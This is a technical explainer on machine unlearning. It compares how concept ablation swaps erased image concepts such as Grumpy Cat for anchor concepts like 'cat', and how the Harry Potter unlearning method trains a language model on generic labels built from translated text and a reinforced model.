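# Substitute targets in unlearning: anchor concepts in image generators and generic labels in language models

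## Why unlearning needs something to put in the gap

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for making a trained AI model forget part of what it learned, without training a new model from scratch. Someone may withdraw consent for the use of their personal data, a publisher may object to a model that recites its novels, or a painter may not want a model to imitate their style. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates policymakers' interest to about 2016 and connects it to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. The paper notes that the word now covers both removal (taking the effect of certain training data out of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) and suppression (making unwanted content less likely to appear in the output). Most unlearning methods for generative AI use suppression.

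Some unlearning methods make a model forget by teaching it what to produce instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) altered an image generator so that a prompt for "Grumpy Cat", a cat famous from internet jokes, produces a picture of an ordinary cat. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained a language model to continue passages from the Harry Potter novels roughly as it would if the names in them were ordinary ones. In both cases, someone has to choose the substitute. Knowing what each kind of model computes helps explain why the researchers wanted one.

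### Noise predictions and next tokens

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise a little at a time. To train one, engineers take a real picture x₀ and mix in random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here t is the timestep. As t grows, α_t shrinks, so x_t goes from a nearly clean picture to pure noise. The network Φ receives the noisy picture, the timestep and a caption c, and must predict the noise that was added. The training loss is the distance between the added noise ε and the network's prediction, ‖ε − Φ(x_t, c, t)‖, averaged over many pictures, captions and timesteps. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise. Kumari and colleagues used 50 such steps for their test images.

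The caption enters through a text encoder, which turns the words into lists of numbers, and through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the picture draw on the words relevant to it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design, and Stable Diffusion, the model that Kumari and colleagues worked on, follows it. In cross-attention, the picture supplies the queries and the text alone supplies the keys and values, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains. Changing only the part that processes text can therefore change how the model responds to certain words. Many systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. As *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes, training leaves out the caption at random, so the network also learns to predict noise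 without a prompt. At generation time, the program combines the predictions made with and without the prompt in a way that exaggerates the difference between them.

The model therefore predicts slightly different noise for the same patch of static under "photo of a Grumpy Cat" than under "photo of a cat". To change what the model draws for a prompt, you change the noise it predicts under that prompt.

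A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Eldan and Russinovich report the probabilities that a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B gave to the words that could follow "Harry Potter studies": 22.4% for "magic", 16.7% for "at", 8.6% for "the", and smaller amounts for many others. During training, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At 22.4% the loss is about 1.5, and at 1% it would be about 4.6. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

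### The model that never saw the data

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition of perfect unlearning. It divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and takes as the ideal a model retrained only on the retain set. An unlearned model succeeds to the extent that it behaves like this retrained model.

Retraining a model from scratch takes far more computation than unlearning. Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, while Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning procedure took about one. Kumari and colleagues' method takes about five minutes per concept. The difference is greater for larger models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million to train. A company could batch deletion requests, as Bogen and colleagues note,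 but it would still have to retrain the model many times.

Retraining is also an imperfect ideal, and Bogen and colleagues put the phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data excluded unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because the data include people's own licensed photographs from places such as Disney World. Anyone who retrains a model to remove a concept must first decide which data belong to that concept, and may leave the concept in the model by choosing too narrowly or remove other things by choosing too broadly.

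The ideal, a model retrained without the subject, would still produce an output when a prompt mentions that subject. A language model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would still have to spread 100% of its probability over possible next tokens after "Harry Potter studies", and Eldan and Russinovich suggest it might continue with "art" or "the sciences". The ideal therefore includes a replacement for the missing knowledge, but nobody has the retrained model, so nobody can check what that replacement is.

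### Pushing away and nothing else

The obvious low-effort alternative to a substitute target is to run training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text or picture, so raising the loss on the same material might make the model forget it. Researchers call this loss maximisation or gradient ascent.

Kumari and colleagues tried gradient ascent first on images. They stopped raising the loss once it reached 1 and added a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. The pictures still became noisier the longer they trained, as one would expect, because the program makes a picture by removing predicted noise and they had taught the network to predict noise badly. The damage also spread to related concepts. When they erased R2D2, the Star Wars robot, pictures of BB8, another robot from the films, drifted further from the original model's output than they did under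 their own method. *UNO* (2025) reports a similar problem in a much smaller setting, a generator of handwritten digits, where 49 steps of gradient ascent against the digit 1 caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that nobody meant to remove.

Eldan and Russinovich describe two failures in text. In one passage, Harry Potter introduces himself with "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry". A model that predicts "Harry" here may just be good at English, since the name also appears a few words earlier. Penalising the prediction makes the model unlearn what "my name is" means and does little to remove the novels. The same is true of most tokens in most books. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) provides some later evidence for this. It finds that a model with catastrophic forgetting disregards all the tokens in its prompt and produces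 nonsense, and it attributes this to a loss that penalises relevant and irrelevant tokens alike.

Their other example is the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are", after which the original model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Suppose "Ron" gets 0.60, "Hermione" 0.38, and "a" (as in "a talking cat") 0.02. If unlearning lowers "Ron" to 0.10 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, their probabilities grow in proportion, because the total must still be one. "Hermione" rises to 0.855 and "a" only to 0.045, so the most likely answer changes from one correct name to another.

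Actual training can be worse than this proportional sharing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a single step of gradient ascent and finds that it moves probability from unlikely tokens to the most likely one. The effect grows as the penalised answer becomes less likely. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this "squeezing effect" in whole answers. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and collected alternative answers from the original model, which they ranked by the model's probability for each. The likeliest alternatives were also the closest in meaning to the answer being unlearned, and their probability rose early in unlearning. For example, one invented author writes her books in English. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent proposed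 by Zhang and colleagues, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English.

If training continues, it suppresses the alternatives too. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern a probability seesaw, in which the second-ranked token takes first place and training then suppresses that one as well, until random tokens are left. In Li and colleagues' test, a model after gradient ascent answered a question about someone's parents by repeating the word "always".

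The loss function explains part of this. Gradient ascent pushes on a token's score with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the model is 99% sure of "Ron", 1 − p is only 0.01, so it takes many steps to shift a fact the model knows well, as Eldan and Russinovich observed. When the probability of "Ron" has fallen to 1%, 1 − p is 0.99. Zhang and colleagues show that the push doesn't fade after the model has forgotten, so the model keeps diverging at a steady rate. Ordinary training can't lower the loss below zero, but gradient ascent can raise it without limit. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can grow indefinitely under these conditions. In practice, Zhang and colleagues saw forgetting improve briefly and then get worse, while general performance dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish.

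Xu and colleagues measured how much unlearning degrades a model's text by having GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5 on a dataset of private details. On the questions targeted for unlearning, the original model scored 4.90, while models trained with four variants of gradient ascent scored between 1.01 and 1.20, even though every variant included a term meant to protect other knowledge. One of these models lost less than a percentage point on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, so a researcher who checked only that exam would have missed the damage.

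The evidence doesn't show that unlearning always fails without a substitute. Eldan and Russinovich themselves mention privacy settings in which plain gradient ascent had worked. In Li and colleagues' results for forgetting a tenth of TOFU, NPO with a term to protect retained data came fairly close to the retrained model, scoring 0.58 to 0.63 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, against 0.64 or 0.65. The evidence is strong against methods that only raise the loss but weaker against the repaired versions, which are criticized mainly because paraphrases of the old answer survive.

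### What should the model produce instead?

Both groups ask nearly the same question. Kumari and colleagues ask "what should be generated instead?" and leave the user to name a broader or similar concept, such as "cat". Eldan and Russinovich ask what next token a model that had never trained on the books would have predicted, and they estimate the answer from the model's own predictions. Attempts to fix gradient ascent have also moved in this direction. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes adding safe answers to the training to keep the model from diverging.

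Once there is an answer, training needs a way to say how far the model is from it. The probabilities that the model should imitate form the teacher distribution. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(teacher ‖ model) = Σ teacher(w) · log [teacher(w) / model(w)]

For each possible token w, the formula divides the teacher's probability by the model's and takes the logarithm. It then averages the results, using the teacher's probabilities as weights. The average is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It becomes large when the model gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

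For the three tokens above, suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.90 to "a" and 0.05 to each of the two friends. These numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Next token | Teacher | Original model | "Ron" pushed down | Model close to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Hermione" | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.855 | 0.10 |
| "a" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.80 |
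| KL divergence from the teacher | 0 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 0.04 |

"Ron" has the same probability in the last two columns, so a test that measured only this probability would rate the two models as equally good at forgetting. But the KL divergence is more than sixty times larger for the model that now outputs "Hermione". Training toward a teacher also has a stopping point, because the divergence cannot go below zero.

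If the teacher puts all its probability on a single token, the formula reduces to −log p for that token, which is the ordinary training loss. Training on a replacement word is therefore a special case of imitating a teacher. For images, the distributions cover whole pictures and are impossible to list in a table, but Kumari and colleagues show that the KL divergence can be reduced by making two noise predictions more similar.

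*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) builds its teacher at the start by altering the original model's probabilities, then keeps it fixed during training. The paper finds that if the teacher changes along with the model, the output tends to collapse into the most frequent token.

### "Target" and "anchor"

The papers use these two words in ways that conflict, sometimes within a single paper.

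| Word | Kumari and colleagues | Eldan and Russinovich |
|---|---|---|
| "target" | The "target concept" is the thing to erase, but a "target distribution" describes its replacement | The "unlearn target" is the text to forget, but the "target labels" are the replacement tokens |
| "anchor" | The "anchor concept" is the replacement, such as "cat" | An "anchor term" is an expression that the method replaces, such as "Hogwarts" |

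An anchor in the image paper is almost the opposite of an anchor in the text paper. The source-code paper adds to the confusion by calling its teacher the "target probability distribution". The terms below therefore avoid "target" for either side and use "anchor" only in two fixed phrases.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Erased concept | What the model should forget, such as Grumpy Cat or the content of the Harry Potter books |
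| Substitute | Whatever training teaches the model to produce in place of the erased concept, in images or in text |
| Anchor concept | The substitute in concept ablation for diffusion models, such as "cat" |
| Anchor term | A distinctive expression of the Harry Potter books that the text method replaces |
| Generic translation | The ordinary expression that takes an anchor term's place, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" |
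| Generic label | The next token that a model ignorant of the erased text would plausibly predict, which then serves as the training label |
| Teacher distribution | The output probabilities that the unlearned model learns to imitate |
| Reinforced model | A copy with extra training on the text to forget, which helps reveal which tokens depend on that text |
| Sibling | Another member of the same class as the erased concept, such as one dog breed for another |
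| Neighbouring knowledge | Concepts or facts close to the erased one that the model should keep |
| Leak | Erased content that the model still produces or recognises after unlearning |
| Fabrication | A false statement about the erased subject that the model makes as if it were known |

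## How concept ablation overwrites one image concept with another

In March 2023, Kumari and colleagues introduced concept ablation, which erases a concept from an image generator by overwriting it with another. Later work treats this as a standard approach. *SELECT* (2025) describes concept erasure in general as redirecting one concept to another, called an anchor, and *M-ErasureBench* (2025) sorts existing methods by whether they use an anchor.

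### From a name to a thousand pictures

The user supplies only two names, such as "Grumpy Cat" and "cat", or "Van Gogh" and "painting". The method needs no photographs of Grumpy Cat and none of the model's original training data. Kumari and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 210 captions of cat images, each including the word "cat". They kept ten captions for testing and had the original model generate 1,000 pictures from the other 200. Then they replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. Each training example has three parts: a picture of an ordinary cat, the caption that produced it (c, such as "photo of a cat") and the altered caption (c*, "photo of a Grumpy Cat").

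To remove a painter's style, the researchers searched for captions close in meaning to the word "painting", generated pictures from them, and then added "in the style of Van Gogh" or a similar phrase to the captions. The number of pictures mattered little. With 200 pictures instead of 1,000, the method removed Grumpy Cat just as well, though other cat breeds came out slightly worse, and using 10,000 brought no improvement. Variety in the captions mattered more, since training was slower when all 1,000 pictures came from only 10 or 50 captions.

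A diffusion model sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly when it receives that picture's original caption. To remove a memorised image like this, concept ablation treats the picture and its caption as the concept to erase. The anchor is a set of paraphrases of the caption that should produce similar content without the copy. For the caption "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, the paraphrases include "Portrait of Anne Graham Lotz". The model may still draw her, as long as it doesn't reproduce that photograph.

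Paraphrases often produce the memorised picture too, so without filtering, the anchor pictures would have included copies of the picture they were meant to replace. Kumari and colleagues kept asking ChatGPT for new paraphrases until they had enough that produced a copy less than 30% of the time. They added some of the paraphrases that produced copies most often to the captions to be overwritten, and used a copy detector to remove any remaining copies from the anchor pictures.

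### From two distributions to a subtraction

After training, a Grumpy Cat caption should give the same range of pictures that the original model gives for the matching cat caption. The original model's output under the cat caption is the teacher distribution. Kumari and colleagues measure the distance to it with the KL divergence:

KL( p_Φ(x₀ … x_T | c) ‖ p_Φ̂(x₀ … x_T | c*) )

Φ is the original network and Φ̂ is the one being trained. The sequence x₀ … x_T is a generation run, from pure noise x_T to the finished picture x₀. The training objective compares two distributions over every possible run, so it cannot be computed directly, but it simplifies in three steps.

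First, each step of a run depends only on the noisy picture just before it and on the caption. The probability of the run is therefore a product: the probability of the starting noise times the probability of each step. The starting noise doesn't depend on the caption, so it cancels. The logarithm of a product is a sum, which leaves one small divergence per step:

Σ_t E[ KL( p_Φ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_Φ̂(x_{t−1} | x_t, c*) ) ]

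E stands for the average over the noisy pictures x_t that the original model passes through on its way to a cat.

Second, each step is a normal distribution. The network determines its mean, and its variance is a fixed setting. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, write out the general formula for the divergence between two normal distributions. When both have the same variance σ², it reduces to

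KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ²

so only the distance between the two means matters.

Third, the mean of each step is a fixed multiple of the noisy picture x_t minus a fixed multiple of the predicted noise. Both networks start from the same x_t, so that part cancels as well and only the noise predictions remain:

Σ_t E[ η_t ‖Φ(x_t, c, t) − Φ̂(x_t, c*, t)‖² ]

The factor η_t collects the constants. To reduce the original divergence, training takes a noisy picture of a cat, computes the noise that the original network predicts under "cat" and the noise that the new network predicts under "Grumpy Cat", and makes the second more like the first. Suppose that for one pixel the two predictions are 0.3 and 0.7. The squared difference is 0.16, and it falls to 0.0025 once the second prediction has moved to 0.35. (These numbers are invented.)

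### The model as its own teacher

Training on this formula as it stands would be slow and use a lot of memory. The noisy pictures would have to come from the original model's own generation runs, and two large networks would have to sit in memory together. Kumari and colleagues take a shortcut for each problem. They make the noisy pictures by adding random noise to the finished cat pictures, as in ordinary training. And they compute both predictions with the network in training:

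L = ‖ sg[Φ̂(x_t, c, t)] − Φ̂(x_t, c*, t) ‖

The loss also includes a weight that depends on the timestep. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means the program computes the prediction for "cat" and then treats it as a constant. Without this, gradient descent could also move the "cat" prediction toward the "Grumpy Cat" prediction, and ordinary cats would start to look like Grumpy Cat.

A stop-gradient doesn't freeze the teacher, however. Every update changes the weights, so the next prediction for "cat" comes from a slightly different network. The shortcut relies on the model's response to "cat" staying about the same during training. In the source-code work described earlier, a teacher that changed along with the model led to collapse. The model has less time to drift in concept ablation, because the standard version runs for only 100 training steps, about three minutes on two GPUs. With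 longer training, the response to "cat" is presumably less likely to stay the same.

Kumari and colleagues also add a regularising loss, which is the ordinary training loss on the cat pictures with their own cat captions:

λ · L(x, c) + L(x, c, c*)

The loss needs this term because the erased name can contain the anchor's name. "Grumpy Cat" includes the word "cat", so changing the first can also change the second. The paper reports setting λ to 1 for Grumpy Cat and for the memorised images. The term protects only the anchor concept. No part of the loss refers to Persian cats when Grumpy Cat is erased, or to Monet when Van Gogh is erased. The general formula in *SELECT*, by contrast, includes a term that keeps the model's behaviour steady on all other concepts.

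### Training on mismatched pairs

There is a simpler way to use the same data. In what Kumari and colleagues call the noise-based variant, they pair the caption "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat and run ordinary training on the pair. The network must then predict the random noise ε that the program really added:

L = ‖ ε − Φ̂(x_t, c*, t) ‖

The model-based variant, which uses the stop-gradient, converged faster than the noise-based variant and its final results were as good or better, with a visible advantage for Nemo, the fish from the Pixar film. The noise-based variant needed 200 steps instead of 100, and raising its learning rate to speed it up left artefacts in the pictures. A likely reason for the difference is that many combinations of picture and noise can produce the same noisy picture. The sampled noise comes from only one of these combinations, while the model's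 prediction for "cat" is close to the average noise across them and so gives a steadier training signal. The difference resembles that between training a language model on a single replacement word and training it on a teacher's full set of probabilities.

### Which weights to change

The researchers compared three sets of weights. The smallest was the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token before the network processes it. The second was the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, where the caption influences the image. The third was the whole U-Net, the network that predicts the noise.

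Changing only the embedding erased the four characters at least as well as changing the cross-attention layers, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought them back. This makes sense because a misspelled name breaks into different tokens, which the training hasn't changed. With the cross-attention layers changed, the characters stayed erased even when their names were misspelled, but siblings were damaged slightly more. For memorised images, changing the whole U-Net worked best, and it took up to 800 steps at twice the learning rate usually used for those weights.

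### Characters and painters

The main measures rely on CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a concept's name, and CLIP accuracy measures how often the picture matches that name better than the anchor's. Both should fall for the erased concept and stay high for its siblings. Kumari and colleagues generated 200 pictures for each concept from ten test prompts.

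| Erased concept | Anchor concept | Siblings that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Grumpy Cat | Cat | British Shorthair, Himalayan, Scottish Fold, Persian |
| Snoopy | Dog | Beagle, Basset Hound, Harrier, English Foxhound |
| Nemo | Fish | Clownfish, goby, damselfish, angelfish |
| R2D2 | Robot | BB8, C-3PO, Wall-E, Baymax |

ChatGPT suggested the siblings, and the researchers kept the four in each group that Stable Diffusion could draw best. Some of these tests are hard because Nemo is himself a clownfish and Snoopy is a beagle. The model-based variant turned all four characters into ordinary members of their class and damaged the siblings less than gradient ascent did. It also preserved the siblings better than two methods that don't change the model's weights: negative prompts, which specify what to avoid, and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each picture away from an unwanted concept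 during generation.

The four painters were Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski, a living fantasy illustrator. For each one, the siblings were the other three and a fifth artist, Jeremy Mann. After training, the model painted the same subjects without the painter's distinctive style. But erasing Van Gogh's style also made some of the paper's Monet pictures worse, and the model could still paint *The Starry Night* from its title.

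To check for wider damage, Kumari and colleagues generated pictures for 30,000 everyday captions and measured how far they were from real photographs using FID, a standard score where lower is better. The altered models did slightly worse, averaging 16.99 against the original model's 16.35.

The method could also erase several concepts at once. All four characters were erased from one model and all four painters from another, with training time growing in proportion to the number of concepts. Another test erased a combination, "kids with guns", using pictures of kids as the anchor. The regularising loss covered kids and guns separately, so the model could still generate each one. Prompts for the combination then produced pictures of children, with the CLIP score for "guns" down from 0.60 to 0.52 and the score for "kids" barely changed.

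### Memorised images

Concept ablation had its largest numerical effect on the eight memorised images. Kumari and colleagues generated pictures from each original caption and counted as copies those that a copy detector rated at least 0.5 similar to the training image. On average, 60.1% of the pictures were copies before ablation and 0.3% afterwards. For a caption about the video game *The Long Dark*, the rate fell from 100% to zero. The highest remaining rate was 1.5%, for a caption that was the file name of a Van Gogh café picture.

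The original test covered only eight images and used captions that the training had directly overwritten. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a much larger set of memorised images and trained fifteen times longer than the original paper. The model still reproduced more than a quarter of the images from their own captions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kowalczuk and colleagues counted an image as retained if even one of ten attempts copied it, though they also required a closer match. For seven captions, they found no paraphrase they could use as an anchor, because every version still triggered the memorised image. The method had no substitute for those images, so they stayed in the model.

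### Training on pictures of the erased concept

The standard version puts the teacher first in the KL divergence, so the average is over the teacher's pictures, and the network's two predictions are compared on noisy pictures of ordinary cats. Kumari and colleagues also tried the reverse order, which compares the predictions on noisy pictures of Grumpy Cat instead. The subtraction stays the same because the divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is identical in both directions.

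The researchers approximated the true reverse divergence by averaging over a fixed set of pictures from the original model. The true divergence would average over whatever the model in training currently generates for "Grumpy Cat", and those pictures would soon stop showing Grumpy Cat.

The reverse version did marginally better on painters and slightly worse on characters, where it lowered the scores of siblings. It succeeded most clearly with Van Gogh, because it also removed famous paintings that the standard version had left in place. One possible explanation is that the standard version corrects the network's predictions on ordinary paintings, never on a half-finished Van Gogh, and those corrections may not carry over to a picture that already has the swirls of *The Starry Night*. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

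Concept ablation can use real pictures of the erased concept instead of generated ones. The method still worked with ten real images each of Van Gogh's work and Grumpy Cat, though more slowly for the cat. Someone has to caption the real pictures by hand, which makes the method much less convenient.

### The claim that the anchor hardly matters

Kumari and colleagues write that their method is robust to the choice of anchor concept. Their evidence is one experiment on one concept, Grumpy Cat, which they erased twice more, once with "British Shorthair cat" as the anchor and once with "Felidae", the scientific name for the cat family. Both anchors worked well.

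This shows that a user doesn't have to find the exact word "cat", but little more, because both alternatives are also kinds of cat, one narrower than the original anchor and one broader. The researchers didn't try a distant anchor such as "car" or an empty prompt, and they didn't vary the anchor for a painter. They also judged the result mainly by whether Grumpy Cat disappeared, which is the easier half of the task. An anchor could remove Grumpy Cat completely and still damage the model's images of Persian cats more than another anchor would.

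The loss allows any concept as the anchor, even one that isn't sensible. Kumari and colleagues mention overwriting Grumpy Cat with Garfield as a possible misuse. The general class has remained a common default. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) still has a fixed rule of using the immediate parent category if there is a clear one, and otherwise a clearly different concept of the same kind. For painters it uses "a painting", much as the 2023 paper did. Novello and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which anchor is best, and later experiments comparing anchors directly found that the choice matters.

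### What happened when others ran the method

In *Unmasking the Veil*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) repeated the main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They looked for the same trends rather than the same numbers, and averaged each score over only 25 images, or 10 for memorised images. The model-based variant again beat the noise-based one for both Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh.

They also tried prompts that describe the erased concept without naming it. After they erased R2D2, a request for a brave white and blue astromech droid with two legs did not produce him. The titles "Cafe terrace at night" and "Vase with 15 sunflowers" did not produce Van Gogh's style either, although the original paper had found a painting that could still be generated from its title. But after they erased a memorised image associated with "bitcoin", a vague sentence about volatile cryptocurrency investments produced it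 again.

The settings for erasing a character worked less well on brand logos, leaving recognisable parts of trademarks on objects. Garg and Tiwari got cleaner results by training the whole U-Net, turning off the usual random changes to the training pictures, and using "logo" as the anchor. In a study, 33 participants judged this version better at removing the trademark in 38 of 45 pairs of pictures. But the CLIP score for the anchor also fell, and the researchers suspect that the model had begun to lose the general concept of a logo. Participants preferred the new version's pictures of the anchor in 46 of 65 pairs, but they compared them with pictures made using the character settings, not with pictures from the untouched model.

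The finding that fits least well with the original paper is that erasing one concept can degrade images of distant ones. After Garg and Tiwari erased Grumpy Cat, the model drew poorly composed dogs, and after they erased Snoopy, it drew poor cats. They show example pictures but don't measure how common the problem is. The FID result over 30,000 captions suggested that general quality had barely changed, but the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because an average over everyday scenes could hide damage to a few subjects.

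Novello and colleagues trained with the standard loss and a general-class anchor for 2,000 steps, rather than the original 100, and measured CLIP accuracy for six concepts.

| Concept | Original model | After erasing Grumpy Cat | After erasing Dalí |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grumpy Cat | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Snoopy | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Wall-E | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| R2D2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Van Gogh | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
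| Dalí | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Erasing a painter made the model worse at generating a cartoon dog, which has no obvious connection to him. Training for this long damages unrelated concepts, but the figures don't show how much of that damage is already present after 100 steps.

Part of the problem is the squared difference, which gives the most weight to examples where the two predictions are furthest apart, so a few extreme cases can change the model's weights a lot. Novello and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, which has the same ideal solution but reduces the influence of large mismatches. With this loss, erasing Dalí left accuracy at 1.00 for Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Wall-E and R2D2. Erasing Grumpy Cat left Snoopy at 0.97, but Grumpy Cat's own accuracy fell only to 0.70, compared with 0.53 under the old loss, so some of the protection came with weaker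 erasure. The new loss barely helped Van Gogh, whose accuracy after Dalí was erased was 0.53, compared with 0.50 under the old loss.

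## How the Harry Potter method builds generic labels

Concept ablation needs one substitute per concept, because a word such as "cat" can stand for a whole class of pictures. A language model, however, predicts a token at every position in a text, and a model not trained on the Harry Potter books would predict a different word after "Harry Potter studies" than after "the scar on his". Eldan and Russinovich therefore used the model's own predictions to compute a separate substitute, called a generic label, for nearly every position in about three million tokens of text.

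The text to forget was the novels (2.1 million tokens) and synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them (another million tokens). The main experiments used the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The researchers also tried the method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, after adding the books to its training data. They describe those results as very similar but give no numbers.

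### A dictionary of 1,500 expressions

The researchers gave GPT-4 random passages from the text and asked it to list the names and expressions unique to the books. For each one, GPT-4 also had to suggest a generic alternative that would fit the passage. Each passage produced a small dictionary, and together these dictionaries contained about 1,500 anchor terms with their generic translations.

| Anchor term | Generic translation |
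|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Ron | Tom |
| Slytherin | Serpent House |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Apparition | Teleportation |
| house-elves | magic servants |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |
| Marauder's Map | Explorer's Chart |

The translations remove J.K. Rowling's inventions but keep the genre. A story about Jon at Mystic Academy is still about a boy learning magic, and the unlearned model's answers are often still fantasy. For example, the model completes a sentence about the emergency transport for wizards with "Magic Express" instead of "Knight Bus", and calls the bank run by goblins "the Academy of Magic".

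Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that GPT-4 very likely knew the books already, which would have made the dictionary easier to write. They say that preliminary experiments without such knowledge still worked, and they suggest that counting how often word sequences occur could also find the distinctive expressions. They are less confident about non-fiction. A textbook has fewer invented names to replace, and much of what a publisher might want removed consists of ideas.

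### Predicting on one text, training on another

The program splits the books into 512-token blocks and replaces every anchor term with its generic translation. The original model then predicts the next token at each position in the translated block. For example, if an ordinary name replaces "Harry Potter" in a sentence, the likely words after "studies" might include "art".

In training, however, the model receives the original block as input. It learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would continue a sentence about an ordinary person.

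Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts", so the training examples had to keep some of the original names and replace what usually follows them. A cruder approach would be to give "Harry" the embedding of "Jon", so that the model treats the two names as the same. They reject this because the story would still be in the model under other names, and a user could recover it by swapping the names in the prompt and then translating the answer back.

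The original and translated texts don't line up token by token, since "Mystic Academy" may have more tokens than "Hogwarts". The program records which position in the translated block corresponds to each position in the original. The Llama 2 tokenizer adds a complication by splitting "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

The researchers show the labels for a passage in which Harry, Ron and Hermione search for a gold cup.

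| Next word in the book | Generic label |
|---|---|
| "Ron" (Hermione is clutching at him) | "her" |
| "Harry" (he is speaking) | "Jack" |
| "Ravenclaw" (its first token) | "the" |
| "wands" (they are pointing them) | "gaze" |

When the model learns to predict "Jack", its input still contains "Hermione" and "Ron" from earlier in the passage. Training therefore discourages book-specific words in the contexts that would normally produce them. It disrupts predictions of ordinary words less than gradient ascent does, because their labels are usually what the original model would have predicted.

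### Subtracting what the books add

The translated text can still contain hints. If a passage mentions magic servants and a Fortune Elixir, the original model may well predict "magic" as the next word. To find the predictions that depend on the books, Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy of Llama 2 on the whole text for three more passes. This reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione and "The scar on his" with "forehead", although neither prompt mentions Harry Potter. If the reinforced model gives a token a higher score than the original model does, some of that score probably comes from the books.

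The method lowers the scores of these tokens:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so only increases from v_baseline to v_reinforced count. The multiplier α is 5. In the full method, the original model produces v_baseline from the translated text, and the reinforced model produces v_reinforced from the original text.

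Here is the calculation for the words after "Harry Potter studies", with invented logits.

| Next token | Original model, translated text | Reinforced model, original text | Change | Penalty (5 × increase) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "magic" | 8.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 | 15.0 | −7.0 |
| "at" | 7.5 | 7.7 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| "art" | 7.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

"Art" has the highest final score and becomes the label. With α set to zero, the label would be "magic", because the translated text alone did not remove it. When α is 5, the labels are sensitive to small changes in score. "At" starts ahead of "art", but a rise of just 0.2 in its score is enough to put it behind, and that rise could easily be an accident of the extra training.

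Without ReLU, the formula would raise the score of every token whose score fell. "Art" would end up at 17, which does no harm here, but an absurd word whose score fell from 0 to −5 would end up at 25 and become the label. Eldan and Russinovich report that the version with ReLU seemed to work better.

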